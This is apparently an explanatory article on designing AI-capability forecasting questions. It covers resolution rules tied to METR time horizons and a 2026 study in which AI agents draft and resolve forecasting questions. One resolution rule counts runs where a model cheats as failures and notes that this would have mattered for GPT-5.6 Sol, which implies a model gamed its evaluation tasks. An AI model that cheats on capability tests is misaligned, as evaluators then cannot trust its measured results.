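- Only tasks with automatic scoring count, and runs in which the model cheats count as failures.
- If METR changes its tasks, the organisers convert the thresholds with a straight-line link on a log scale, provided that METR has measured at least 20 models on both versions. For the trend question, the starting value must come from the new version too.
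- If METR reports only that a horizon is above some value, lower thresholds resolve "yes".
- In every other case, three judges named in advance estimate the horizon on the November 2026 tasks. They may use the growth of other measures, but not their levels.

Forecasters need about three minutes to read the clause, and organisers need much longer to write it. The rule on cheating could decide the answers by itself, as it would have for GPT-5.6 Sol. Using judges adds some subjectivity, but it means organisers don't have to annul the question just when AI has become too capable for the tests to measure.

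### What AI can do for question writers

AI can now write acceptable forecasting questions in bulk. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) started with 2,500 news articles and company forecasts. AI agents with web access drafted 14,073 questions and added precise resolution criteria. Other agents rated each question for quality, ambiguity and whether an AI could resolve it. Only questions with top marks on all three passed, and 1,499 remained after duplicates were removed.

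A human expert checked 100 of these questions and found three that should have been annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate an annulment rate of 3.9%, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, but their interval of 1.1% to 8.4% includes the Metaculus rate. Of 149 questions, other experts accepted 112, called 25 trivial or uninteresting, and judged 12 ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

AI also resolved the questions, and the expert found four errors in the 100 checked. The expert needed 13 minutes per question, so resolving all 1,499 by hand would have taken about 325 hours.

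The system was weak on two kinds of question that matter for AI. When a large institution announced a plan, the system often generated a question about whether it would happen within about three months, and the answer was almost always "no". Questions about AI laws and company promises could easily have the same problem. The agents also struggled to confirm that something obscure had not happened, because a lack of search results doesn't prove it. This would make it hard to resolve a question such as whether any developer has reported a certain Cybench score. One of the AI models used to resolve questions would not have annulled any of them, even those whose data source had never published the figure.

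Bosse and colleagues treat relevance to decisions as a secondary aim because it depends on who will use the forecast. But their system accepts any text as a starting point, so a laboratory could give it a safety plan instead of a news article and have it draft questions about each threshold. The laboratory's staff would then check the thresholds and write the fallback rules.
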